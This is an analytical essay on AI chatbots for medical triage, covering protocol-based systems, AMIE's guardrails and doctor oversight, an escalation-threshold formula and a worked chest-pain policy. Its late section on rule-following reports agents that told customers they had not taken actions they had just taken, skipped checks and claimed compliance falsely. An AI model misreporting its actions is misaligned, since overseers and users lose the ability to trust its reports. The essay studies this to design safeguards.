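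Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, use 314 of the Schmitt-Thompson protocols for adults. Their system works from the kind of note a nurse writes during a call and does not talk to the patient. The median note in their tests was 81 words long. GPT-5.2 extracts the main complaint from the note and chooses one of the 50 protocols with the most similar titles. It then marks every question in that protocol true or false.

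Ordinary code then finds the most urgent question marked true and assigns that question's disposition, as a nurse would. If the question includes a prompt to use a more suitable protocol, the system switches to that protocol and starts again. The code also combines the parts of compound questions. For example, one question requires both vomiting and blood or black material in the vomit, with an exception for a few red streaks that appeared only once.

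Both designs leave a record of the protocol, the questions and the answers, so a doctor can find the answer that led to a bad recommendation. A clinic can also edit TriageMD's flowcharts without retraining the model. But neither team tested what happens when a nurse or doctor is allowed to override the result.

### The same model with and without the protocol

Janiszewski and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on 566 simulated cases in four ways.

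| What GPT-5.2 did | Correct disposition | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a disposition unaided | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Searched the web, then chose | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Read the selected protocol, then chose | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Answered the protocol's questions, with code setting the disposition | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the protocol to read. Taking the final decision away from the model added another five percentage points and made each result traceable to one question.

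The gap between 47% and 95% partly reflects how finely the protocols divide dispositions. These cases had 14, and a model that advised seeing a doctor within four hours instead of 24 would be marked wrong. When the dispositions are grouped into five broad levels of urgency, the unaided model under-triaged 4% of cases and over-triaged 35%, while the full system under-triaged 3% and over-triaged 2%. The protocol therefore prevented many needless referrals in this test, but very few serious underestimates of urgency.

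The protocol also made the system more consistent. The researchers ran 50 of the cases ten times each, using the five broad levels. The full system was right all ten times in 47 cases, compared with 28 for the unaided model. In another 12 cases, the unaided model was wrong all ten times, so repeating the question would not have exposed the mistake.

This test strongly favours the protocol, though. The clinical team that publishes the protocols also produced the cases, each to test a particular question. A language model drafted the cases, and experienced nurses edited and checked them. An answer counted as correct if it matched the protocol, which the unaided model had never been given. If the protocol put a dangerous symptom at too low a level, a system that copied the mistake would still be marked correct. The researchers work mainly for Vstorm, a software company that develops products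 with the protocols' owner, and they tested their own system.

They also used GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, so a newer model, or the same one with more time to reason, might do better unaided. Five expert nurses chose the correct disposition 94.4% of the time on the 50 cases, and the full system got 49 (98%) right. That difference is too small to show that the system triages better than nurses.

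The full system's accuracy fell sharply on cases that other researchers had written, to 41% in one set of 43 cases and 58% in another set of 37. Clinical experts thought these cases lacked details that a nurse would have asked for. Janiszewski and colleagues do not report how GPT-5.2 did on them without the protocol. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same model with and without a triage protocol in live conversations with real patients.

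### Choosing the wrong protocol

TriageMD's weakest step is its first, choosing a flowchart. Liu and colleagues had four language models play patients and write 2,000 opening messages each, and the system chose the intended flowchart for 84.7% of the messages. The higher figure in the paper's abstract, 95.3%, is how often the intended flowchart was among the three closest matches.

The researchers suggest showing users those three charts as well as the system's own choice. That would help only if users recognise the right chart, and the people Bean and colleagues studied were poor at picking out a chatbot's correct suggestions.

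Some mistakes look harmless, such as sending a wheezing teenager to the chart for difficulty breathing, which probably covers similar dangers. Another simulated patient, a 12-year-old girl, described a strange, uncomfortable feeling in her chest that was making her a bit anxious, and the system selected the chart for anxiety instead of the one for chest pain. A chart for anxiety may not include the questions that would reveal a heart or lung problem, and TriageMD has no way to detect the mistake and start again.

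Nurses also vary in the protocols they choose, but with the Schmitt-Thompson set they can use two protocols and take the more urgent result. Janiszewski and colleagues' system selects one protocol and switches only if the question that settles the case contains a prompt to do so. A patient with two unrelated symptoms could therefore get a disposition based on the milder one.

### Misreading an answer

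TriageMD did better at interpreting replies. Liu and colleagues tested it on 37,200 simulated answers from each of the four models, and it responded acceptably to 99.1%. This is a generous measure. The researchers also accepted a misreading if the system recognised that it was uncertain, because it would ask again before moving on.

When replies were vague, such as "I doubt it, but I guess it's possible", the system picked the wrong answer 21% of the time but nearly always treated it as uncertain, making a confident mistake in only 0.3% of these cases. Confident mistakes were more common with short replies, at 1.9%, perhaps because one of the models playing patients tended to write unclear short replies.

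Small errors accumulate over a conversation. If a user answers five questions and the model has a 0.9% chance of misreading each answer, it will misread at least one in about 4% of conversations. Including errors in choosing a flowchart, about one in five conversations will contain a mistake. Many of those mistakes would not change the advice, but Liu and colleagues tested flowchart selection and answer reading separately and did not measure how often a simulated patient reached the right recommendation. They also did not test real patients, who may contradict themselves or answer a different question from the one asked.

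Asking people to confirm an uncertain answer is sensible for most questions but risky for red flags. Mia Clarke's father answered "pretty, pretty floppy", and a chatbot that treated that answer as uncertain could repeat the NHS 111 adviser's mistake.

Even so, answering one question at a time guards against a model overlooking what a patient says after describing the main complaint. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points during nurse–patient encounters, some of them simulated, and found that this later information did not improve their triage. In a protocol, a late answer can still determine the disposition if the model classifies it correctly.

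### Gaps in the protocol

In 9 of the 566 cases (1.6%), Janiszewski and colleagues' system reached the end of the protocol without marking any question true, and gave no disposition. The researchers scored these cases as under-triage. A service would need to decide in advance what to do with such patients, and sending them to a nurse seems the obvious choice. TriageMD already has a similar rule, which tells the user to seek medical attention if no flowchart fits.

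TriageMD's flowcharts, taken from a 2011 book, allow only two answers to each question. Someone who is asked whether they are more than three months pregnant and does not know cannot continue. Liu and colleagues propose a third path for uncertain answers, which could lead to a different question or to a clinician.

The protocols also assume a nurse is listening and can bring in a patient who sounds very ill. A typed message or a short note may not show how the patient sounds, so a system could work through every written question and still lack one of the nurse's main safeguards.

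### Questions that nobody asks

Janiszewski and colleagues' system treats anything missing from the note as absent. If the nurse did not write down whether a patient had chest pain, the system answers "false" to the question about chest pain. This worked well on cases written to include the deciding fact, but it is probably a major reason for the poor results on the less detailed outside cases. In one set of those cases, more than half the errors were cases where the system gave no answer.

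The software could instead mark missing facts "unknown" and ask about them, as a nurse would. The researchers are developing a version that does this or passes the case to a nurse, but they have not yet published results.

Google took a different approach with AMIE, a medical chatbot that chooses its own questions. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each with a checklist of ten red-flag symptoms to cover. AMIE elicited 64.2% of the red flags, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions. The researchers acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who were not used to working this way.

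AMIE still missed more than a third of the red flags. A list of required questions could reduce these omissions while letting the model ask others.

### AMIE's guardrails and the doctor who signs off

In this version of AMIE, a written rule allows the chatbot to take a patient's history but forbids it to give an individual diagnosis or recommend treatment, tests or a referral. A second model checks each reply against a written definition with examples, and can revise the reply up to three times before the patient sees it. Although the rule is explicit, applying it still depends on a model's learned judgment.

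AMIE still gave advice in 6 of the 60 conversations, even though the second model had checked every message. The actors' instructions encouraged them to ask about their diagnosis. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants did about as well as AMIE, avoiding advice in 91.7% of consultations, compared with 90% for AMIE and 71.7% for doctors.

After the conversation, AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a likely diagnosis and next steps. A doctor reviews the transcript and can edit both documents. The doctor then either approves the message or arranges a further consultation. The doctor therefore has much more freedom than a nurse has under the Schmitt-Thompson rule against downgrading.

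Having a doctor approve AMIE's messages is a useful safeguard, but a weaker one than it sounds. The doctors approved 93.3% of the messages, some after editing, and their edits often added a missing escalation. But independent doctors rated the final decision favourably in only half of AMIE's cases, mostly because they thought the reviewer had not edited the notes properly. Editing did not improve the diagnoses in 93.3% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%.

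Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less time than a complete consultation by text had taken doctors in an earlier study. The doctor also doesn't have to be present during the conversation, which is part of the appeal. This works for a persistent cough, but someone having a heart attack cannot wait for a doctor to review the case. A service using AMIE this way would need a separate rule for telling patients to call an ambulance during the conversation.

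Google's researchers and a Boston hospital later tried AMIE with real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report on 100 adults who used it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version could suggest possible diagnoses for patients to discuss at the appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live and had four written reasons to stop it:

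- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- serious distress caused by the chatbot;
- potential for clinical harm; or
- a request from the patient to stop.

The doctors stopped none of the conversations, which is encouraging, but the true rate of stopped conversations could still be as high as about 3%. The study excluded mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, so it provides little evidence about how AMIE would handle an emergency.

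The doctors stepped in with comments three times, once to ask further questions to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a mistake about the date of an operation. The first two comments dealt with red-flag checks and safety-netting, which a written protocol can require on every call.

General practices in Britain have begun using AI tools that analyse patients' requests, estimate their urgency and suggest where to send them. Some combine machine learning with written clinical rules. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) report that a human still makes the final decision, and that there is limited evidence on these tools at a patient's first contact with the health service. Their evaluation should finish by the end of January 2027. It relies largely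 on interviews, workshops and reviews of existing evidence, so it is unlikely to show how many emergencies the tools miss.

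## What the cases share, and a worked escalation policy for an AI assistant

All these services and systems leave part of the triage decision to written rules and part to judgment, but how they divide it varies considerably.

| | Who decides | Written part | Who may override | Main errors | Record | Changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt-Thompson lines | Nurse | Questions, order, dispositions | Nurse, upwards; some doctors, downwards | Needless referrals | Protocol and disposition; a misunderstood answer leaves no trace | Yearly revision, plus local edits |
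| NHS 111 | Lay adviser, then often a clinician | Adviser's questions and result | Clinician, mostly downwards | Adviser: needless urgency. Clinician: missed emergencies | Data from each triage; some recordings missing | National release about every 12 weeks |
| Dutch out-of-hours services | Nurse, under a GP | Questions and suggested urgency | Nurse, either way | Both kinds | Suggested urgency; final urgency sometimes missing | Editorial board, with written reasons |
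| Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alert | Dispatcher | Only the alarm threshold | Dispatcher may ignore it | False alarms | Call, warning and response (in the trial) | Retraining or a new threshold |
| ChatGPT Health | Model, then user | No published red flags | User may ignore it | In one test, needless visits and a missed asthma attack | Nothing public | New model versions |
| Protocol software by Janiszewski and colleagues | Code, using a model's answers | Questions, order, dispositions | Nobody, in the tests | No disposition when the note lacks detail | Every question and answer | New edition of the protocols |

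The telephone services all ask about the most dangerous possibilities first. Most also make more needless referrals than dangerous mistakes, as one would expect if the people who wrote the questions thought a missed emergency much worse than a wasted trip. But NHS 111's clinicians told 16% of the patients whom hospitals rated very urgent that they could wait more than six hours. Dutch staff underestimated the urgency of 41% of calls from actors and overestimated it in 1%, often because they had skipped the question that mattered.

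The services differ most in who may lower the urgency. Nurses using the Schmitt-Thompson protocols should almost never lower it, while NHS 111's clinicians do so in three calls out of four. Where a service allows it, a trained person has usually spoken to the patient first and is responsible for the decision. An AI assistant working alone has no such person, which is a good reason to let its model raise the urgency but not lower it.

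Records tend to be worst at the point where someone's judgment replaces the rule, as with the Dutch nurses' unrecorded overrides.

### How likely must an emergency be?

Someone who writes an escalation rule has to decide how small a risk is worth acting on. Let *p* be the probability that a user is having an emergency, C_over the loss from a needless escalation, and C_under the loss from a missed emergency. Assume that correct decisions carry no loss.

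If the assistant escalates, it makes a mistake only when there is no emergency, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_over. If it does not escalate, the expected cost is *p* × C_under. Escalating is better when

*p* × C_under > (1 − *p*) × C_over,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as escalating needlessly, the assistant should escalate when the probability of an emergency is above 1/51, or about 2%. This means accepting up to 50 needless escalations to catch one more emergency.

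Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, used the same reasoning to decide when a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis should treat the patient. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write their threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing *B* with C_under and *H* with C_over gives the formula above.

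C_under should therefore include only the harm that escalation would have prevented, so a death that no hospital could have averted does not count. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the definition of the disease and again in the harm from missing it. A team would make this mistake if it defined an emergency as any case that ended in death and then counted death as the harm from missing one.

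People may also disagree about how bad each kind of error is. A user who expects a large ambulance bill might think a needless trip is twice as bad as the people who wrote the rule did, which would raise the threshold from 2% to 3.8%.

We can also use the formula to work out how much worse a cut-off assumes a miss to be than a needless response. A 25% cut-off in the Dutch model for breathless callers implies that a miss is only three times as bad as a needless urgent response. Acting on every cardiac-arrest warning in Copenhagen would have meant sending about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest caught, which makes sense only if missing an arrest is at least 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance needlessly.

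Chest pain alone puts a patient close to a 2% threshold, and a few answers can move them well above or below it. Manten and colleagues cite estimates that 1.5–3.6% of patients who contact out-of-hours care about chest pain have acute coronary syndrome. Sending everyone in would mean 66 needless escalations for each case at the lower figure and 27 at the upper. *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage* gives a wider range, 1.5–10%, for underlying heart conditions among primary-care patients with chest pain.

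Pauker and Kassirer described a second threshold, which separates patients who need a test from those a doctor should treat at once. For an AI assistant, the equivalent of a test is a question. The assistant should ask one when the answer could change its decision, and stop asking once the risk is clearly high enough to escalate.

Every assistant that escalates has a threshold, even if nobody chose it. With a trained model, outsiders can only estimate the threshold by submitting cases. With a written rule, a doctor can object that "pain for more than five minutes in anyone over 50" will send in too many people, or too few. But the rule alone doesn't show how many times worse the designers considered a missed emergency than an unnecessary escalation, so they should write down that ratio and the number of escalations they expect.

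### A policy for chest pain

TriageLogic's *Chest Pain* (2015) is an edition of the Schmitt-Thompson protocol for adults. This edition is good enough for an example, but the publisher revises its protocols every year, so a real service would need the current text and its own doctors' approval. TriageLogic's *Alphabetical Index* (2026) still lists chest pain as a separate topic. The table shortens the protocol's questions.

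| Minimum disposition | A yes to any of these |
|---|---|
| Call an ambulance now | Severe trouble breathing; passed out; visible sweat on the face; or pain for over five minutes in someone who is over 50, is over 30 with a risk factor such as smoking or diabetes, has heart disease, feels pressure or heaviness, or got no relief from nitroglycerin |
| Emergency department now | Severe pain; pain in the arm, shoulder or jaw; any difficulty breathing; racing or irregular heartbeat; cocaine in the last three days; a previous blood clot; major surgery in the past month |
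| Emergency department now, or an office if the doctor approves | Any other pain lasting over five minutes; attacks that are getting worse or more frequent; dizziness; coughing up blood |
| Doctor today | Fever; attacks that continue for more than three days; all other chest pain |
| Home care | Mild pains that last a few seconds each |

Software cannot apply this list as it stands. The row "All other patients with chest pain" comes before home care, so a program that stops at the first yes would send everyone to a doctor and never reach the last row. A nurse understands that "all other" leaves out people with fleeting pains, but a program would need that exception written into the rule.

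With that correction, the policy could work as follows.

1. **Start.** If a user mentions chest pain, pressure or tightness, the model checks whether someone has it now. If the message leaves this unclear, the assistant asks.
2. **Emergency checks.** The assistant asks the ambulance questions before discussing anything else, skipping any the user has already answered.
3. **Three possible answers.** The model records each answer as yes, no or unknown, with the user's words. It asks about an unknown red flag and never records it as absent.
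4. **Minimum.** Code finds the first yes and sets the minimum disposition.
5. **Raising the level.** The model may choose a more urgent disposition and must give a reason. It cannot choose a less urgent one.
6. **No reply.** If the user does not answer a red-flag question after a second request, the assistant advises going to the emergency department and says which signs mean calling an ambulance.
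7. **Call-back conditions.** A user who can stay at home hears that severe pain, constant pain for over five minutes, difficulty breathing, fever or feeling worse means seeking help again. The protocol expects mild pains to go within three days, so the assistant gives that limit too.
8. **Log.** The software saves the rule version, the answers, any change by the model and the message it sent.

The third step corrects a weakness in Janiszewski and colleagues' system, which treats anything a nurse's note doesn't mention as absent. The sixth step will send in some users who have just lost interest. That seems acceptable for chest pain, where the starting risk is near the threshold, but it would be excessive for a sore throat.

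The log should separate advice that applies now from conditional advice, as *CARE-Bench* does when it scores chatbots. If the patient has no pain now, "Call an ambulance if the pain comes back" does not count as urgent escalation. Advice to see a doctor still counts when it comes with further questions. Without this distinction, an assistant could appear to have escalated every case by ending each answer with a warning.

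### Two users

A 58-year-old man asks an assistant to shorten an email and mentions that he has had a heavy feeling in his chest for 20 minutes, probably from lunch. His message already answers yes to an ambulance question, because the feeling is heavy and has lasted more than five minutes. The assistant does not need to ask his age or anything else.

The assistant tells him to call 911 and leaves the email for later. According to the protocol's notes, a nurse should give only that instruction, because asking about aspirin and allergies delays the call. If the man replies that his wife thinks it is indigestion, the disposition stays the same. The log might look like this.

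| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule version | Chest pain 3.2 |
| Pain now | Yes: "heavy feeling in my chest" |
| Over five minutes | Yes: "20 minutes" |
| Pressure or heaviness | Yes: "heavy" |
| Breathing, fainting, sweating | Unknown; not needed |
| Disposition from the rule | Ambulance |
| Change by the model | None |
| Message sent | Call 911 now |

The other user is a 31-year-old woman who smokes. She lifted weights yesterday, and since then one spot on her chest has hurt when she presses it or twists. She asks how long a pulled muscle takes to heal. She is over 30, has a risk factor and has been in pain for more than five minutes, so under the rule she should call an ambulance.

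This is probably bad advice. According to the protocol's own notes, strained rib muscles cause pain in one place, and the pain changes with position. If her true risk of an emergency is 0.2% and a miss is 50 times as harmful as a needless escalation, the expected harm of sending her in is about ten times that of not sending her. She may also ignore the assistant the next time it tells her to call an ambulance.

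The model is not allowed to lower her disposition. A nurse or doctor could, if the assistant's operator employed one. Otherwise, the operator would have to change the rule to help her. The Marburg Heart Score would give her no points, because she is young, has no known artery disease, does not suspect her heart and can reproduce the pain by pressing. But that score missed more major events than the Dutch standard in its prospective test. The operator could search its logs for similar users, ask doctors to propose an exception, and check how many real emergencies the exception would have missed.

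### How well models follow written rules

The policy depends on the model following the rules. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open-weight models as customer-service agents for a simulated bank. The bank's 1,746-word manual covered topics including refunds, identity checks and a 14-day right to withdraw from a loan. Each model handled 156 cases with five versions of the surrounding software. Across all the models, the agents acted correctly in 87–92% of cases, depending on the version, but one model's score varied by 11.5 percentage points.

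The agents almost always followed rules about order, such as checking a customer's identity before revealing a balance. In three of the versions, they broke none of these rules in 144 relevant episodes each. They did much worse when a rule required them to count days, and in the loan-withdrawal cases they were right only 67–71% of the time, whatever the software. An assistant should therefore be able to ask the emergency questions first, but code should work out whether an operation on 9 November falls within the past month.

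When the agents had to search for the manual's text, they also broke rules more often if they failed to find the relevant section (17.1% of episodes) than if they found it (10.3%). The text of the chest-pain policy should therefore load automatically once the policy starts to apply. When a second copy of the same model reviewed each action and message, violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4%, and the agents did not refuse more legitimate requests. The reviewer did not improve results in the loan-withdrawal cases, probably because it made the same mistakes with dates as the agents.

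In 26% of violations, the agent told the customer that it had not taken an action it had just taken. Someone who read only the conversation would have thought the agent had complied. An assistant that can alert a contact or place a call should therefore log what the software did as well as what the model told the user.

Huyut used models of moderate size with their reasoning turned off, so stronger models may do better. But *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested frontier agents on handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, and the best passed only 36.2% of trials. Agents skipped checks, followed a nearby request instead of the policy, or said they had complied when they had not.

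The two results are closer than they look, because *HANDBOOK.md* required an agent to meet every criterion to pass. The benchmark has 824 criteria across 65 simulated companies, about 13 each. If agents met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, they would meet all 13 in about 34% of trials. A chest-pain policy should therefore be short, and the software should prompt the model about one answer at a time instead of giving it a whole handbook.

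Pressure can make agents follow rules less reliably. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) tested agents under appeals to authority, urgency and empathy, and found that agents which still completed their tasks often broke far more rules. Huyut found no clear effect from milder pressure, in the form of an impatient customer and a reminder about satisfaction targets. In the chest-pain policy, code sets the minimum disposition, so a frightened or insistent user cannot talk the model into a lower one. But the user might persuade the model to record a yes as a no, so auditors should compare the recorded answers with the user's words.

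Giving a model the text of the rules is not enough either. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) found that supplying the relevant regulation helped agents obey EU law but did not guarantee that they would.

### The case for judgment

A written list covers only the dangers its writers anticipated. Suppose a 62-year-old woman with diabetes mentions chest twinges that last a few seconds and says she has felt exhausted and nauseated since last night. The 2015 questions don't cover nausea. A nurse who thought she sounded very weak would send her in, but a typed message may not convey that weakness, and under the rule she would stay home. According to the protocol's background notes, women are more likely to have unusual symptoms of heart trouble, and some people, including some with diabetes, have no chest pain at all. A model that had learned this could recognize that her symptoms might come from her heart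 and choose a more urgent disposition.

Judgment may also help when a user has several complaints. Taking the most urgent answer can miss cases where two moderate warnings together are more serious than either alone. Suppose a patient's risk starts at 0.5%, and each of two independent facts multiplies the odds of an emergency by 2.5. One fact raises the risk to 1.2%, below the 2% threshold, but both raise it to 3.0%. A nurse following a list that covers each fact separately would keep this patient at home unless the list also included a question about the combination.

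The 31-year-old smoker illustrates the other advantage, fewer false alarms. The evidence for models is weaker here. In Janiszewski and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 over-triaged far more often alone than with the protocol, but the protocol also defined the right answers. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) found that two models were fairly reliable when they agreed on self-care, but not when they agreed on urgent review. Such agreement might help a nurse decide which cases to consider downgrading, but it does not justify letting the models downgrade cases on their own.

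In medicine, human judgment sometimes does better than a formula. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* found that clinicians had a relative advantage over vital-sign scores in predicting intensive care admission. The researchers suggest that clinicians also considered what carers and ambulance crews told them and how the patient was changing. But other clinicians decide who enters intensive care, and they may have been responding to the same impressions. The triage staff could also see their patients, which a chatbot usually cannot do.

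Psychologists have studied a more general version of this question for a century. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois on 21 facts, such as whether they had ever held a job. As Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, the total score predicted parole violations at least as well as two prison psychiatrists did. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected similar comparisons in a 1954 book and concluded that statistical prediction was never worse than experts' judgment when both had the same information.

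Later reviews mostly agree. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6–16%. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which is worrying for telephone triage. But the gap can be small. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, a model was 67% accurate at predicting which patients would stop injuring themselves and their therapists were 63% accurate, a difference that chance could easily explain. More confident therapists were no more accurate.

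Recht argues that Meehl's result follows almost automatically from judging predictions by their average success. In a group of people with the same recorded facts *x*, some share *q*ₓ will turn out to have an emergency. If the losses from over-escalation (C_over) and under-escalation (C_under) don't vary from person to person, the best policy is to escalate everyone in the group when *q*ₓ is above C_over / (C_over + C_under), and no one otherwise. A nurse who treats two people in the group differently can improve on this only by knowing something the record leaves out.

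Meehl accepted that experts sometimes know relevant facts that a statistical table leaves out. In his example, a table gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the professor has just broken a leg. He proposed counting how often experts are right when they say a case is different. Dutch nurses' overrides passed that test for stroke symptoms but not for breathlessness. An assistant's operator could use the log to test the model's upgrades in the same way. With a 2% threshold, the upgrades are worthwhile if they catch at least one emergency for every 50 needless escalations.

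This research gives more support to a division of labour, in which the model turns the user's words into answers and a rule based on outcomes combines them, than to the claim that every written rule beats every model. It does not establish that claim, because Meehl's argument is about rules that use the rates of past outcomes, and experts wrote most triage protocols from opinion. Spek and colleagues, for example, describe the Dutch standard as mainly expert-based. A language model is also statistical, but its makers may not have trained it on what happened to people who described chest pain.

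Recht also warns that statistical rules go out of date as populations change, and that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades. Each rule therefore needs a review date as well as a version number.

### Where the analogy breaks

People who call a nurse line want advice about a symptom, but someone who mentions chest pain to a general-purpose assistant may be writing a novel, describing a grandfather's heart attack or asking for help with an email. The Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content guide tells nurses to triage fully when in doubt, even if a caller only wants information, and to record the refusal if a caller with symptoms declines triage. An assistant that copied this would interrupt many people who had no symptoms. It could instead ask whether anyone has the pain now, which takes the user a few seconds and is worth asking even when the risk is far below 2%.

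A nurse line can also help callers get care. The guide lets nurses transfer a caller to 911 or call on the patient's behalf, and under the 2015 protocol some patients go to an office if their doctor approves. Most assistants can only give advice, and they may not know which country the user is in, let alone whether a clinic is open. With no doctor available to approve an office visit, the safe course is to tell those patients to go to the emergency department, so the same rule leads to more needless visits when an assistant uses it.

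Follow-up is also harder for an assistant. Nurses should ask whether the caller is comfortable with the plan and, if not, arrange a visit or another call within an hour. An assistant may never hear from the user again, so its operator does not know whether the man with the heavy feeling called an ambulance, or whether he had a heart attack. Without such outcomes, nobody can calculate sensitivity or learn whether a 2% threshold was met. Operators could ask users for permission to follow up or to check their medical records, but those who agreed might differ from those who did not.

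Some subjects have no good outcome data even in principle. If a company reports a threatening message to the police and no attack follows, it cannot tell whether the report prevented one or the user was never dangerous. Researchers can still test whether a model obeys the company's reporting rule, as Huyut did with banking rules. But a high score would not show that the rule was good, and whoever set the threshold would have to rely mainly on their own judgment about which mistake is worse.
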